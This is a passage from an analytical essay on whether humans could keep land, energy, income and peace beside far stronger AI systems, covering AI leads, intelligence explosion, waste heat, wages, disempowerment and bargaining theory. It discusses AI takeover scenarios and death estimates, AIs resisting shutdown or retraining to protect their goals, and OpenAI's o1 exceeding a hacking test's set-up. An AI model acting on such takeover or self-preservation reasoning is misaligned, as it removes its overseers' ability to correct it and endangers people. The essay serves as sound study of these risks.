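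Suppliers also help followers, because a chip maker or cloud company usually earns more from ten customers than from one. Bresnick (2026), in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*, argues that the infrastructure behind America's advantage in chips and cloud services also helps Chinese models spread. Employees who change jobs take methods with them, but this doesn't always help the follower. Wang says that many Chinese researchers go to the United States for higher pay, more computers and talented colleagues, so the movement of staff between the two countries may favour the leader.

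A government or company can also close some of these channels. Parekh reports that in November Washington and the American laboratories acted against smuggling, rentals and distillation at the same time, and he puts the American lead at nine months, up from between three and six. If a company keeps its best model to itself, outsiders cannot distill it because they cannot collect its answers. Withholding a model for safety could therefore widen the lead, though the company would give up income that would help pay for the next one.

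Copying also takes time, which becomes a bigger handicap as progress speeds up. If a follower always needs six months to copy the leader, it is behind by a factor of 1.4 when capability doubles every year and by a factor of 64 when it doubles every month. Hanson's leaks could continue just as before but no longer keep followers close to the leader. The exception would be a leak that delivered the finished system at once, such as theft of the trained model, if the thief had enough computers to run it.

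### When software improves itself

*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a 2025 paper from the Oxford research organisation Forethought, examined how fast doubling times could shrink. In it, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson imagined AI systems doing all the work of improving AI software on a fixed stock of chips. The result depends on r, the number of times software quality doubles each time the total research done so far doubles. If r is 1, better AI researchers exactly offset the growing difficulty of the problems, and growth stays exponential. Growth slows if r is below 1, and each doubling arrives sooner than the last if r is above 1. Eth and Davidson leaned towards thinking that r was above 1.

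In the simplest version of this model, each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, or 29 per cent less time if r is 2 but only 11 per cent less if r is 1.2. For the doubling time to fall from a year to a month, the software would have to become 144 times better if r is 2 and about three million times better if r is 1.2. A modest r could therefore give an explosion in theory, but the software could reach its limits before a three-month lead became decisive.

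The need for experiments further raises the threshold for accelerating growth. With Tadepalli's weights and a fixed stock of research computers, doubling AI labour multiplies research output by only 2^0.55, an increase of about 46 per cent. Growth would then accelerate only if r were above about 1.8. People who expect an explosion reply that much better researchers would design experiments that need less computing and learn more from each one. That is plausible, but the evidence comes from human research in which labour and computing mostly grew together, so their effects are hard to separate.

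In a follow-up paper the same year, Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated that once AI had fully automated AI research, there was about a 60 per cent chance of more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20 per cent chance of more than ten. A three-month lead would equal nine months of progress at the old pace if research became three times faster, and thirty months if it became ten times faster.

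Such a gap in software might not last long. If software has a ceiling, a follower on the same path reaches it three months after the leader, and from then on whichever has more computers is ahead. To make a software lead last, the leader would have to use those three months to do something its rivals couldn't undo, such as disabling their data centres or securing most of the world's chips. Rivals who expected this might act first.

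### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

An economy can make a temporary lead last by using it to build more factories and power stations. In another 2025 Forethought paper, *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?*, Davidson argued that if AI and robots made growth accelerate, the leading country could come to produce nearly everything in the world without attacking anyone.

Suppose one country produces a quarter of world output and the rest of the world is nine months behind it on the same growth path. The leader's share would rise to about 36 per cent if economies doubled every year, and to more than 99 per cent if they doubled every month. In the second case, other countries would still be getting richer very quickly, but their economies would soon be tiny in comparison.

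History gives only weak support for the idea that the leading developer could pull decisively ahead. The economist Angus Maddison estimated that Britain's share of world output rose from about 5 per cent in 1820 to 9 per cent in 1870, when Britain was the leading industrial power. Its share never came close to half, and Germany and the United States soon learned its methods. But Britain's economy took decades to double, so imitators had plenty of time to catch up.

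A country whose economy doubled every month would need huge amounts of copper, land and electricity, much of it outside its borders. Its neighbours could sell these at a high price, ask for technology or a share of the new industry in return, or refuse to sell. They would have the most influence early on, before the leader had machines that could mine poorer ores or recycle everything. Neighbours that sold too cheaply at the start might have nothing left to bargain with a year later. Governments would do this bargaining, so a single company could outgrow the rest of the world only if its own government let it keep control of the chips and factories.

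### What would favour one power, and what would favour many

The clearest sign of a coming singleton would be a doubling time that shrank while the second company's lag behind the leader stayed the same or grew. At late-2026 speeds, a rival can make up a four-month lead with its next model. If doublings came every few weeks and the second company still took four months to match the first, nobody could count on the balance lasting. Another bad sign would be acceleration that continued while a company's research compute stayed flat, since the software would then be improving itself without much help from new hardware.

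If rivals caught up quickly with the leading developer, a world with many powers would be more likely, especially if they matched its internal models as well as its public ones. Evidence that progress slows whenever companies run short of computers would also point to that outcome, because several companies and at least two countries can build data centres. If METR or a similar organisation could examine every leading developer by the same method, the results would show whether all of them were accelerating or only one.

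The progress of Chinese laboratories over the next year will be a useful test. If they stay within nine months of the American leaders despite the new restrictions, followers can keep up with far fewer chips and less copying than Parekh's account suggests they need, and a world with many powers becomes more likely. If they fall two years behind while progress speeds up, the wider gap will show how much the earlier balance depended on American chips and models. Several American companies might still be level with one another, but whether they counted as separate powers would depend on whether their government could make them act as one.

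## Whether stronger systems would leave humans land, energy and income

Whether one power dominates or several survive, unenhanced humans will need food, a tolerable climate and a way to pay for what they can't make themselves. Providing all of this would take a very small share of what a superintelligence could eventually own, but it might not agree to do so.

### A small share of the Sun

Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion (4.5 × 10^-10) of the Sun's light. This is the area of Earth's disc, πr², divided by the area of a sphere around the Sun at Earth's distance, 4πd², where r is 6,400 kilometres and d is 150 million kilometres. Some enthusiasts for fast AI progress conclude that superintelligences would leave Earth alone, because the rest of the solar system would give them all they could want.

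Yudkowsky disputed this in 2024 in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, published by his institute, MIRI. If an AI surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, leaving a gap so that daylight still reached Earth would mean giving up 4.5 × 10^-10 of the energy it could collect. The same fraction of the French businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion is about $77. Arnault could easily afford to send a particular stranger $77, but his wealth is no reason to expect him to want to.

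Yudkowsky also explains why an AI might want that last half-billionth. Companies train AI to solve hard problems, and this rewards persistence. In 2024 OpenAI gave its model o1 a hacking test in which the target computer had failed to start. The model searched the network, found a way to start the target, and had it print the answer. A developer would consider an AI that was content with one solar panel in the woods a failure, and would build another. So even if most AIs were easygoing, a single one that wasn't could still take the half-billionth, provided that the others didn't stop it.

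Readers who discussed *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* online pointed out that Arnault does give money away. One put his donations at around $100 million, over a million times the amount Yudkowsky's comparison asks for. But Arnault chooses the causes he gives to, so his example is only reassuring if an AI would choose humans as a cause. Another reader objected that humans would be asking to keep something they already have, which is more sympathetic than asking for a gift. That is true when the request is made to someone who recognises ownership, which an AI might not. A third imagined a distant successor of today's models asking why humans had a better claim than all the generations of machines in between. This is less of a problem than it sounds, because a million claims of the same size would still take up less than a twentieth of one per cent of the total.

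### Reasons to pay it

Paul Christiano thinks an AI that cared about humans only very slightly could still spare them. In a reply to Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?*, he guessed that killing humans would gain an AI only a billionth to a trillionth more resources. Sparing them would mainly cause delay, because building industry as fast as possible would wreck the climate. He guessed that keeping Earth habitable would slow the machines by about a month. For comparison, a trillionth of humanity's income is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on things they barely care about.

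In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt estimates people's chances of survival if AIs seized power against their developers' wishes. He thinks it about 85 per cent likely that such AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, and about 20 per cent likely that a small motive would not be enough. Together these give people roughly a 70 per cent chance of surviving the AIs' industrial growth through small motives alone. People could also die in the takeover itself, or because an AI wanted them dead. Allowing for all these risks, he expects about half of everyone alive to die and puts the chance of extinction at 25 per cent. He calls these estimates low-effort guesses.

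An AI's slight concern for humans would protect them only if it were concern for the people who actually exist. Soares finds it fairly likely that an AI would care a little about something resembling humans, but he expects it to build an improved version and not keep the originals. The AI would also have to care about how people want to live. Greenblatt notes that a very small motive might keep people alive only in a shelter while the oceans boiled, or only as uploads. Yudkowsky calculates that at 100 watts each, eight billion human bodies run on 800 gigawatts. That is about one part in 200,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth, so an AI could keep everyone alive on very little energy and still take their land.

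Rivalry between AIs may be a bigger danger than indifference. If all the AIs waited a month, they would lose almost nothing in the long run. But if two equal rivals are doubling their industry every month, one that waits a month to protect the climate ends up half the size of the other. Christiano thinks this kind of conflict is the most likely reason humanity would die after an AI takeover. So a world of many powers might give a weak community an ally, but any power that slowed down to spare the community could fall too far behind the others, unless they all agreed to wait.

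Humans might instead keep land and energy through trade. Yudkowsky compares this to selling Arnault a biscuit for $77. Arnault would have to value the biscuit at more than $77 and be unable to buy one for less elsewhere. For trade to protect Earth, humans would have to supply something worth more to the AI than whatever it could make with the same sunlight and ground. The best candidates are things that only real humans can provide, such as evidence of how an evolved species behaves, though a few thousand humans might be enough for that. Greenblatt adds that an AI might preserve humans because it expected to meet aliens who would pay for them. Some aliens would then have to care about humans in particular.

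A stranger proposal relies on the AI's uncertainty about whether it is in a simulation. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, supposes that a civilisation like ours builds a superintelligence that serves it. With a little of its wealth, the civilisation could simulate worlds in which an AI has just taken over. If the simulated AI leaves people free on Earth, the civilisation gives it ten real planets. If it doesn't, the best it can expect is a server to run on. An AI that had just taken over our world couldn't tell whether it was in one of these simulations. If it thought the probability that it was in one was p, it would gain an average of 10p planets by sparing Earth and lose an average of 1 − p. It should therefore spare Earth if p is above 1/11, or about 9 per cent.

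The calculation is simple, but it depends on many assumptions. The successful civilisation has to exist, keep its promise, and simulate AIs with roughly the right goals. The AI has to want planets outside the simulation, and it has to commit to sparing humans before it is clever enough to tell whether it is in a simulation. Nobody else can be running as many simulations that reward the opposite choice. Soares has suggested that humanity might be 75 lucky coin tosses away from success, in which case the worlds that succeeded would be too rare to secure even one star for those that failed. Matolcsi replies that the successful worlds needn't have split from ours recently, since a history that split off 200 years ago could also produce people willing to make the trade.

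A simpler version, without simulations, came from one of Yudkowsky's readers, who suggested that an AI might keep humans alive to show other AIs that it doesn't betray those who helped it. Another reader replied that a superintelligence would see humans as a type of rock, and that nobody earns a reputation for how they treat rocks. The suggestion works better if several powerful AIs already share Earth, because each would have real others to reassure, but those others would still have to care how humans are treated.

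Yudkowsky and Soares are not persuaded by these arguments. *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, a web page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, calls it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. Christiano and Greenblatt have the stronger argument about resources, because a superintelligence would need only a tiny share of its own to keep humans alive. Neither side has much evidence about what a superintelligence would care about.

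### How much heat Earth can take

The solar system has plenty of room, but Earth would become crowded much sooner. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power (a terawatt is a trillion watts), and Earth intercepts about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight. Nearly all the power people use ends up as heat, including the power that turns motors and runs computers. According to *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024), this heat now adds about 0.04 watts per square metre averaged over Earth's surface, which is negligible compared with the effect of greenhouse gases.

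Waste heat wouldn't stay negligible if energy use kept growing. New heat equal to 1 per cent of the sunlight Earth intercepts would be 1,740 terawatts, or 87 times what humanity uses now. It would add about 3.4 watts per square metre, compared with 3.93 for a doubling of carbon dioxide, according to the IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science. Energy use would reach that level after 6.4 doublings. That would take about 225 years at 2 per cent growth a year, roughly the average of the industrial era, or about half a year if energy use doubled every month.

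Later doublings would do much more damage. Balbi and Lingam's simple climate model gives about 1°C of warming from the first 1 per cent, not counting feedbacks such as extra water vapour in the air. Warming would reach 6°C after about nine doublings, which might be enough to cause a global collapse of biodiversity. After about twelve, it would reach 42°C, and Earth could begin to lose its oceans.

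The limit applies to any energy source that adds heat to the planet. Fission and fusion release energy that would otherwise have stayed in atomic nuclei, and a satellite that beams power down delivers sunlight that would have missed the Earth. More efficient power stations would waste less, but the electricity they supplied would still become heat. Pueyo (2018) makes this point about fusion and space-based solar power in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*. He expects superintelligence to loosen the limits on growth at first, but thinks faster growth could soon use up the gain.

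Solar panels on the ground are different because Earth would have absorbed most of that sunlight anyway. They add heat only to the extent that they are darker than what they cover. Earth reflects about 30 per cent of the sunlight it receives. On ground that reflects the same share, perfect panels that turned all the light into electricity would add 0.3 units of heat for each unit of electricity. A more realistic panel, which reflects a tenth of the light and turns a fifth of the rest into electricity, would add about 1.1 units, compared with about three for a typical nuclear plant.

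But these panels would need to cover around 50 million square kilometres, a third of all the land on Earth, to supply 1,740 terawatts, because sunlight at the surface averages about 185 watts per square metre over day and night. In the river basin, the industrial zone could run on fusion without taking the fields, but this would heat the valley. Running on sunlight would affect the climate less, though the zone might then need the fields for panels.

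The zone's neighbours would feel the heat first. UCAR's *Anthropogenic Heat Flux*, a data page from an American consortium for atmospheric research, puts the average heat from human activity at 0.39 watts per square metre over the continental United States, roughly ten times the world average, and 0.68 over western Europe, roughly seventeen times. The zone's owners would also have some interest in a cool planet, because computers need cooling, but machines could run at temperatures that kill crops.

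### If machine industry moved into space

Moving heavy industry off Earth would solve most of this. In space, it could draw on two billion times as much sunlight as Earth receives and radiate its heat away without warming Earth. Power beamed back to Earth would still count towards the limit, but designs and scientific results would not, since they can be sent as information.

Some machines would have reasons to stay on Earth. A radio signal takes about 2.6 seconds to reach the Moon and return. That would feel like a month to a mind running a million times faster than a human one, as in Vinge's prison example. AIs that traded or competed with others on Earth might not accept such a delay. Earth also has the mines, factories and power stations they would need to build anything in space, so their industry would probably have to grow here before it could leave.

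If machine industry moved off Earth, its collectors near the Sun would eventually shade the farmers' fields unless their owners left a gap. By then the owners would be enormously rich, and they would give up only half a billionth of their income by leaving one. The worst time for the farmers is probably earlier, when the industry is still on Earth and its owners are afraid of falling behind their rivals. A month's delay or a few thousand square kilometres of flat land could then matter a good deal to the owners.

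### Comparative advantage and the price of a field

People normally pay for land and energy, so what humans could earn matters. Economists often answer fears about automation with comparative advantage, David Ricardo's principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

Suppose an AI in the industrial zone can produce either 100 engineering designs or 20 crates of vegetables in an hour, and a farmer can produce either one design or two crates. For each crate it grows, the AI gives up five designs, while the farmer gives up half a design. If they trade one crate for two designs, the AI gives up two designs for each crate instead of five, and the farmer gets two designs for each crate instead of half a design. Both gain, even though the AI is a hundred times better at design and ten times better at farming.

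The farmer does well in this example because the AI's time is scarce. If anyone can copy the AI, and each copy uses electricity worth one crate an hour, copies will compete until 100 designs sell for about one crate. A farmer without land who spends eight hours on designs then earns 0.08 of a crate, and if she needs a crate a day to live, she will starve. She would also be outbid if she tried to rent a field, because a copy gets 20 crates an hour from the same field and can offer 19 of them in rent after paying for its electricity, while she can offer at most two.

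Ricardo's principle still holds in the second case, but it only shows that specialising and trading beats not trading. It doesn't guarantee that anyone can live on the proceeds. Yudkowsky gives the example of Europeans in the Americas, who could have traded peacefully with the people already there, but didn't necessarily gain more from those people's labour than from taking their land.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), by Matthew Barnett, puts the argument into a standard economic model. Output is Y = A·L^a·K^b·W^c, where A is technology, L is labour, K is capital such as factories, W is land, and the exponents add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more worker, which is proportional to A·L^(a−1)·K^b·W^c.

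Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. If AI multiplies the supply of labour by 1,000 and nothing else changes, wages fall to about 6 per cent of their old level. If factories also multiply by 1,000, wages fall by only half, and doubling A would restore them. Barnett therefore thinks wages could rise for many years while technology improves quickly. But technology has physical limits and the supply of land is fixed, so he expects wages to fall eventually. He puts the chance that they drop below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

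Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 17*, from the book's online reading group, summarises his chapter on multipolar worlds. If machines can replace people cheaply, human wages fall to roughly the price of the replacement, and capital earns all the income. Having many powers doesn't prevent this, because competition between them drives wages down.

The copies are becoming plentiful. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that the memory chips shipped through 2027 could simultaneously run 33 million to 171 million agents based on leading models. Working around the clock, these agents would put in as many hours as 140 million to 720 million people working 40-hour weeks. The cost of a given level of AI performance has been falling about thirteenfold a year.

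However, wages are not yet close to collapsing. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, published by Anthropic, sets out possible paths to 2030. Even in the most extreme, wages for cognitive work end up 11.5 per cent lower than they would have been without AI, while other wages grow faster. This is compatible with Barnett's forecast, because his argument assumes AI that can replace human workers in every job, which current AI can't yet do.

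Some jobs might keep their value because customers want a human to do them. The economist Tyler Cowen, whom the reading group quotes, expects rich people to go on paying for therapists, motivators and personal servants. This seems likely enough, but if wages elsewhere had collapsed, the customers' money would have to come from capital.

### Living on capital

The owner of the field in the example can stop working and collect up to 19 crates an hour in rent. Hanson similarly expects that as wages fall in his em economy, people will retire and live on shares, land and other property. He has also proposed insurance that would pay out if machines took most jobs. In an economy that doubled every month, $1,000 invested at the same rate would grow to about $4 million in a year.

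Many people have nothing to invest. The World Inequality Report estimated in 2022 that the poorer half of humanity owned about 2 per cent of the world's wealth. *Superintelligence 17* quotes a proposal for governments to buy every citizen a portfolio of shares at eighteen and stop them from selling it immediately. Governments would have to do this before wages collapsed. They would also need a rule for minds that can copy themselves, or the copies would soon exhaust the fund. Bostrom's chapter, which *Superintelligence 17* summarises, suggests making parents provide for their offspring out of their own wealth.

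Pueyo doubts that even the rich could rely on dividends. A firm that pays its owners has less left to reinvest, so firms with no effective owners might outgrow it. Suppose a firm that reinvests everything doubles each month, while a rival pays out a tenth of its earnings and grows by 90 per cent a month. After two years the first firm is 3.4 times as large as the second. That is a serious handicap, but it shrinks if the owners take less. If they took only a millionth of the earnings, the difference would be too small to notice, and a millionth of a vast economy could still feed a lot of people.

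Pueyo also worries that a small share of total income might not feed people if food became expensive enough. The economy could grow enormously in computing and online services while people and machines competed for the land needed to grow food. Hanson's investor with $4 million would be no better off if the price of bread had risen four-thousandfold. People who owned farmland would have more secure access to food than people who owned shares.

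All of this property needs protection. The Grosvenor family still owns much of Mayfair and Belgravia in London, on land it gained through a marriage in 1677. It kept the land through an industrial revolution that took away most of the aristocracy's political power, mainly because the state went on enforcing the family's ownership. Russian landowners had no such protection after the revolution of 1917 and lost their estates within months.

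Humans could lose their land through contracts they freely signed, as well as through confiscation. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, one reader asked how dogs could own property. Nobody could confirm that a dog had understood a sale, so clever traders would soon own everything. Humans who dealt with superintelligences might be in much the same position. An AI trustee could refuse bad offers for them, but they would have to trust it. Machines might respect human property because they relied on the same law among themselves, which raises the question of whether peace between unequals can hold.

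### Losing influence without an attack

Even people who kept their property might lose the political power to defend it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen without any AI seizing control. Institutions serve people partly because people vote, buy things and complain, and partly because institutions can't function without them. Firms need workers and customers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to make and share them. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to keep people satisfied.

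Suppose the farmers and the industrial zone both pay for an authority that manages the river, and the farmers pay 60 per cent. If the zone's contribution doubles every year and the farmers' stays the same, the farmers will be paying less than 5 per cent after five years. Even without a change in the rules, the authority's staff would realise that they depend on the zone's money. If the farmers then left in protest, the authority would lose little of its income.

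Kulveit and colleagues think these losses would reinforce one another. Businesses that no longer needed human workers could lobby for laws that favored machines. AI systems that produced most of the news and entertainment could make those laws seem reasonable, and governments that raised most of their revenue from machines would be slow to object. Each step might look sensible to the people who took it, because a firm or ministry that insisted on human staff would fall behind those that didn't.

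Votes might not be much of a defence either. One member of the reading group on Bostrom's book noted that people want everyone to be able to vote, almost everyone to be free to reproduce, and nobody to be able to buy elections. It is hard to keep all three if a mind can pay to copy itself. The farmers could keep their votes and still be outvoted in every election by an uploaded millionaire's copies.

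The closest historical parallel is states funded mainly by oil. Their rulers can raise money without taxing many people, and often pay less attention to what the public wants. But Norway found large amounts of oil in 1969 and remained a democracy. It already had strong institutions, which suggests that protections set up early can survive after a state stops relying on its citizens' taxes. Even so, the Norwegian state needed Norwegians to staff its ministries, police and army.

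People who contribute little to the economy don't always lose influence. Pensioners do very well out of most democracies, although few of them work. But workers have reasons to support pensioners, because they have parents and expect to grow old themselves. In a machine economy, humans might lack this advantage, since AIs don't expect to become human.

Another objection is that people with loyal AIs would see the problem coming, because anyone could ask an AI adviser whether a new law would weaken them and what to do about it. This would help, but people can't always stop a race they know about. A country that slowed down alone might only lose influence to its neighbours, so the advisers would also need to help people reach agreements.

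The most difficult objection for Kulveit and colleagues concerns what happens when people try to take power back from institutions run by AIs. If the AIs refuse to obey, the danger is disobedient AI after all, even if it took control slowly. If they obey, people haven't really lost control. But this objection overlooks whom the AIs obey. An AI that faithfully serves a ministry or a company can ignore the public without disobeying anyone. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is therefore most convincing as an account of how ordinary people could lose control of institutions that still do as their managers ask, and less convincing as a prediction that all humans, including managers, would lose control.

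Loss of influence also does not have to end in poverty or death. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* describes a future in which AIs look after humans because doing so takes a trivial share of their resources and is completely safe. This could continue indefinitely if the AIs kept their own values from drifting. But the pressures that Kulveit and colleagues describe would act on machine institutions too. A department that looked after humans would use land and energy that other departments wanted, and it would produce nothing they needed in return. If the humans could not object, the department's budget would depend on whether the AIs that set it still cared about humans.

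## Whether peace among unequal systems could hold

AIs that had stopped caring about humans might still leave them alone if the losses from attacking outweighed the gains. Governments make the same calculation about their neighbours, and political scientists have worked out fairly precisely when it leads to peace. Their models fit AI powers of similar strength better than they fit the farmers in the valley, but they still show what the farmers would need for peace.

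### Why a bargain usually beats a fight

War is wasteful, so a settlement can leave both sides better off, as with the two AIs that competed for resources earlier. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational enemies so often fail to settle.

In his model, two sides divide something worth 1. Side A would win a war with probability p, and the winner would take everything. Fighting would reduce A's payoff by c_A and B's by c_B, so on average war is worth p − c_A to A and 1 − p − c_B to B. Both sides do better with any peaceful split that gives A more than p − c_A and less than p + c_B. The width of this range is c_A + c_B, so the more destructive a war would be, the easier it should be to avoid.

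Suppose the industrial zone would beat the valley 95 times out of 100, and a fight would do each side damage equal to 0.1 of what they are dividing. The zone would prefer peace as long as the farmers held less than 0.15, which is their 0.05 chance of winning plus the damage to the zone. If the farmers could wreck the zone's cooling system before they lost, and so raise that damage to 0.3, they could hold up to 0.35. A weak community's share can therefore depend more on the damage it could do than on its chance of winning. But peace could also hold if the zone took everything, because a war would on average leave the farmers worse off than having nothing.

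Fearon found two convincing reasons why rational sides might still fight. One is that they hide their strength. In his example, two states divide $100 and a war costs each of them $20. If each is privately sure of winning, each expects $80 from a war and neither will accept less. Talking may not solve this, because both have a reason to exaggerate their strength, and a state that explains how it would win may spoil its own plan. AI powers would face the same problem if, like today's leading companies, they kept their strongest models hidden.

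The other reason is that the two sides can't trust each other to keep a bargain, for instance because whoever strikes first has a large advantage. Suppose two evenly matched AI powers would each win 65 per cent of the time by attacking first, and fighting would again take 0.1 from each side. Each then needs at least 0.55 to be content with peace, but they have only 1 to divide between them. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Meeting repeatedly doesn't help them, because whoever is killed can't retaliate later.

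He doubted that first-strike advantages alone had caused many wars, since the European powers had been at peace for years while holding the weapons they used in 1914. But an attack on a rival's software might be faster and more complete than any attack those armies could make, so AI powers could have less room to bargain than states have had.

### When one side is losing ground

A bargain can also fail because power is shifting. Suppose humans and AIs share one unit of resources in each period, and neither side discounts the future. Humans would win a fight today with probability 0.5, perhaps because they can still switch off most of the machines. From the next period on, their chance is only 0.05. If they fight, each side loses 0.1 once, and the winner takes everything from then on.

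Over n periods, fighting now is worth 0.5n − 0.1 to the humans. If they keep the peace, they get at most the whole unit in the first period. After that, the AIs could fight for the remaining n − 1 units and expect 0.95(n − 1) − 0.1, so they won't settle for less. That leaves the humans at most 0.05(n − 1) + 0.1 from the later periods. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.05(n − 1) + 0.1 to the humans.

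| Periods at stake | Value to humans of fighting now | The most that peace can credibly give them |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 1.15 |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 10 | 4.9 | 1.55 |

Humans should keep the peace if two periods are at stake but fight if there are three, even though both sides would do better by taking half each. Over three periods, an equal split would give each side 1.5, while a fight gives each 1.4. The AIs might sincerely offer this split, but after the first period they would gain by demanding more, and the humans could no longer stop them. Fearon argues that a declining power attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects to be attacked.

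The speed of a power shift matters as much as its size. If the humans' chance of winning a war in the ten-period case falls from 0.5 to 0.05 in nine equal steps instead of all at once, fighting immediately is still worth 4.9 to them. Peace is worth up to 5.15, and if the AIs give up the first unit, it is worth at least 4.95, however hard they bargain afterwards. The same holds at each later step, so the humans never have a good moment to attack, and they end up just as weak without a war.

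Fearon adds that a rising power may benefit from giving up some of its new strength. In the three-period case, peace could hold if the AIs left humans with a 0.15 chance of winning later instead of 0.05, for example by letting them keep control of some power stations. With ten periods, humans would need a later chance of about 0.42. If civilisation is expected to last for millions of years, even a modest sudden shift in power is therefore worrying.

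The example generously treats humanity as a single player that knows the odds. Real governments might not notice the shift in time, or each might hope that another would act. Once the shift was over, peace would become stable again, on whatever terms the stronger side offered.

### Trade as a reason to keep the peace

Two sides gain more from peace if they can trade with each other. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein base a legal proposal on this idea. They think humans would be safer if AIs could make contracts, own property and sue for damages.

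The argument starts with a prisoner's dilemma between humans and AIs whose goals partly conflict. If the two leave each other alone, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim gets nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, since 5,000 is more than 3,000 and 1,000 is more than nothing. So both attack, and each ends up with 1,000 instead of 3,000.

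An attack by humans includes shutting an AI down or retraining it to pursue different goals. Salib and Goldstein argue that present law makes this the natural choice for owners, because an AI is their property and they have every reason to replace a system whose goals don't quite match their own. The AI then has a reason to resist, and the police and the army would take the owner's side. Threatening the AI with punishment would not deter it further, because it already expects to be shut down or retrained.

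A right not to be deleted would help only in some versions of the game. Suppose the right made human rule mild enough that AIs got 1,500 by obeying and humans got 3,500. The AIs would obey, because rebelling would bring them only 1,000. But if a one-sided attack were worth 3,999 instead of 5,000, the humans would have to give the AIs at least 1,000 to keep them obedient. The humans would then keep less than the 3,000 they could get by leaving the AIs alone. AIs would also doubt that humans would respect the right, since doing so would cost humans money.

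Contracts are different because both sides gain. Salib and Goldstein accept that a contract not to go to war would be worthless, because a breach might leave no court to hear the case, but a contract to swap computing time for a vaccine is small enough for a court to enforce. In their model, each such exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could have gained by a successful surprise attack.

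They would not give AIs every right that people have. They would not let AIs copy themselves freely or improve themselves, because either could suddenly change the balance of power. They would also deny AIs broad privacy rights, which would make it harder for humans to judge an AI's strength. These exceptions closely match Fearon's two causes of war.

Some evidence that trade can promote peace comes from human conflicts. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have had less religious violence, and in one experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian shares to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These results are encouraging, but in neither case could one side do everything the other could do, and do it faster.

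The calculation also favors trade more than it should. Salib and Goldstein let the gains from trade accumulate indefinitely but fix the payoff from victory at 5,000, even though a victorious AI would own all the factories and could go on producing. If it earned 2 a round after winning, the gains from trade would take more than 5,000 exchanges to catch up. If it earned 4 a round, because it used the land better than the humans had, they would never catch up.

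They also say that discounting the future would generally just mean more exchanges. That is true only if the discount is tiny. If each exchange counts for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, an endless series of them adds up to 3,000. A 0.1 per cent chance that trade will end after each exchange has the same effect. Parties that traded thousands of times a day might discount each exchange much less than this, so the argument holds if they can expect trade to last.

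Trade could also make peace better than fighting for humans in the earlier example. With three periods at stake, gaining 0.07 a period from trade would raise the value of peace from 1.2 to 1.41, just above the 1.4 from fighting. With ten periods, humans would need to gain about 0.34 a period. But the gains would have to continue after the shift, and whatever made the AIs so much stronger would probably make human work less useful to them.

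### When humans have little left to sell

Humans could begin by selling land, minerals and computers. Once those were sold, they would have to sell their work. The last section showed how a farmer can gain from trading with an AI that is better at everything, and how copying can destroy that gain. Salib and Goldstein add that much depends on what the AIs are short of.

If an AI is short of computer chips, humans are cheap to employ because their bodies don't need any. The AI could pay people to maintain its servers and keep all its computing for things it cared about more. If it is short of energy, every human worker uses energy the AI wants. An AI that could do the same work with less energy would then do best to seize the power stations and "let humans starve in the dark".

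One hope is that a very capable AI would solve its energy problem, perhaps with fusion, and be left short of chips. On Earth this might not help for long, because fusion heats the planet. The AI would next run short of places to put the heat, and humans need a cool planet too. The chip shortage might not last either if AIs could build more factories.

Salib and Goldstein concede that their argument fails for an AI that could defeat humanity with almost no losses and had no use for its work. They intend it mainly for systems of roughly human ability, within wide margins, and they think an AI would have to be extremely powerful for peace to no longer be in its interest. It would have to win so quickly that humans had no time to destroy their own crops or power stations. In a footnote, they consider a "dead hand" system, modelled on a Soviet one, that would automatically destroy things the AI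 valued after a takeover.

That would give anyone attacking a weak community more to lose, which is what the farmers need. But it would also be a machine for destroying what people live on, and it would have to keep working while a superintelligence looked for a way to disable it. A legal right to trade is much safer and could keep the peace for some years while AIs and humans still needed each other, but unenhanced humans living beside a superintelligence would need something more.

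### Promises that machines could check

In the three-period example, the AIs can't credibly promise to take only half once they are strong. Humans also have difficulty making credible promises about their future behaviour, but a computer program might not if others can read its code.

In his 2004 paper *Program Equilibrium*, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analyzed games in which each player submits a program to play for it, and each program can read the other. Suppose two AI powers play Salib and Goldstein's first game, and both submit a program that leaves the other alone if the two texts are identical and attacks otherwise. The texts match, so each player gets 3,000. If one player secretly submits a different program, the other's program attacks, and the player who switched gets at most 1,000. Neither gains by switching, so peace is stable in a single round, without a court or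 any trade. The programs based on Löb's theorem, described earlier, achieve much the same result without needing identical texts.

A rising AI could solve Fearon's commitment problem if it could show that every later version of itself would stick to an equal split. Humans would then have no reason to attack while they still could. States have never been able to offer such a guarantee.

An AI offering humans a guarantee of peace would face the same verification problems as AIs that want to merge, and it would also have to show that nobody could replace its code overnight. Humans might have to ask another AI whether the guarantee was sound, and then they would be relying on that AI.

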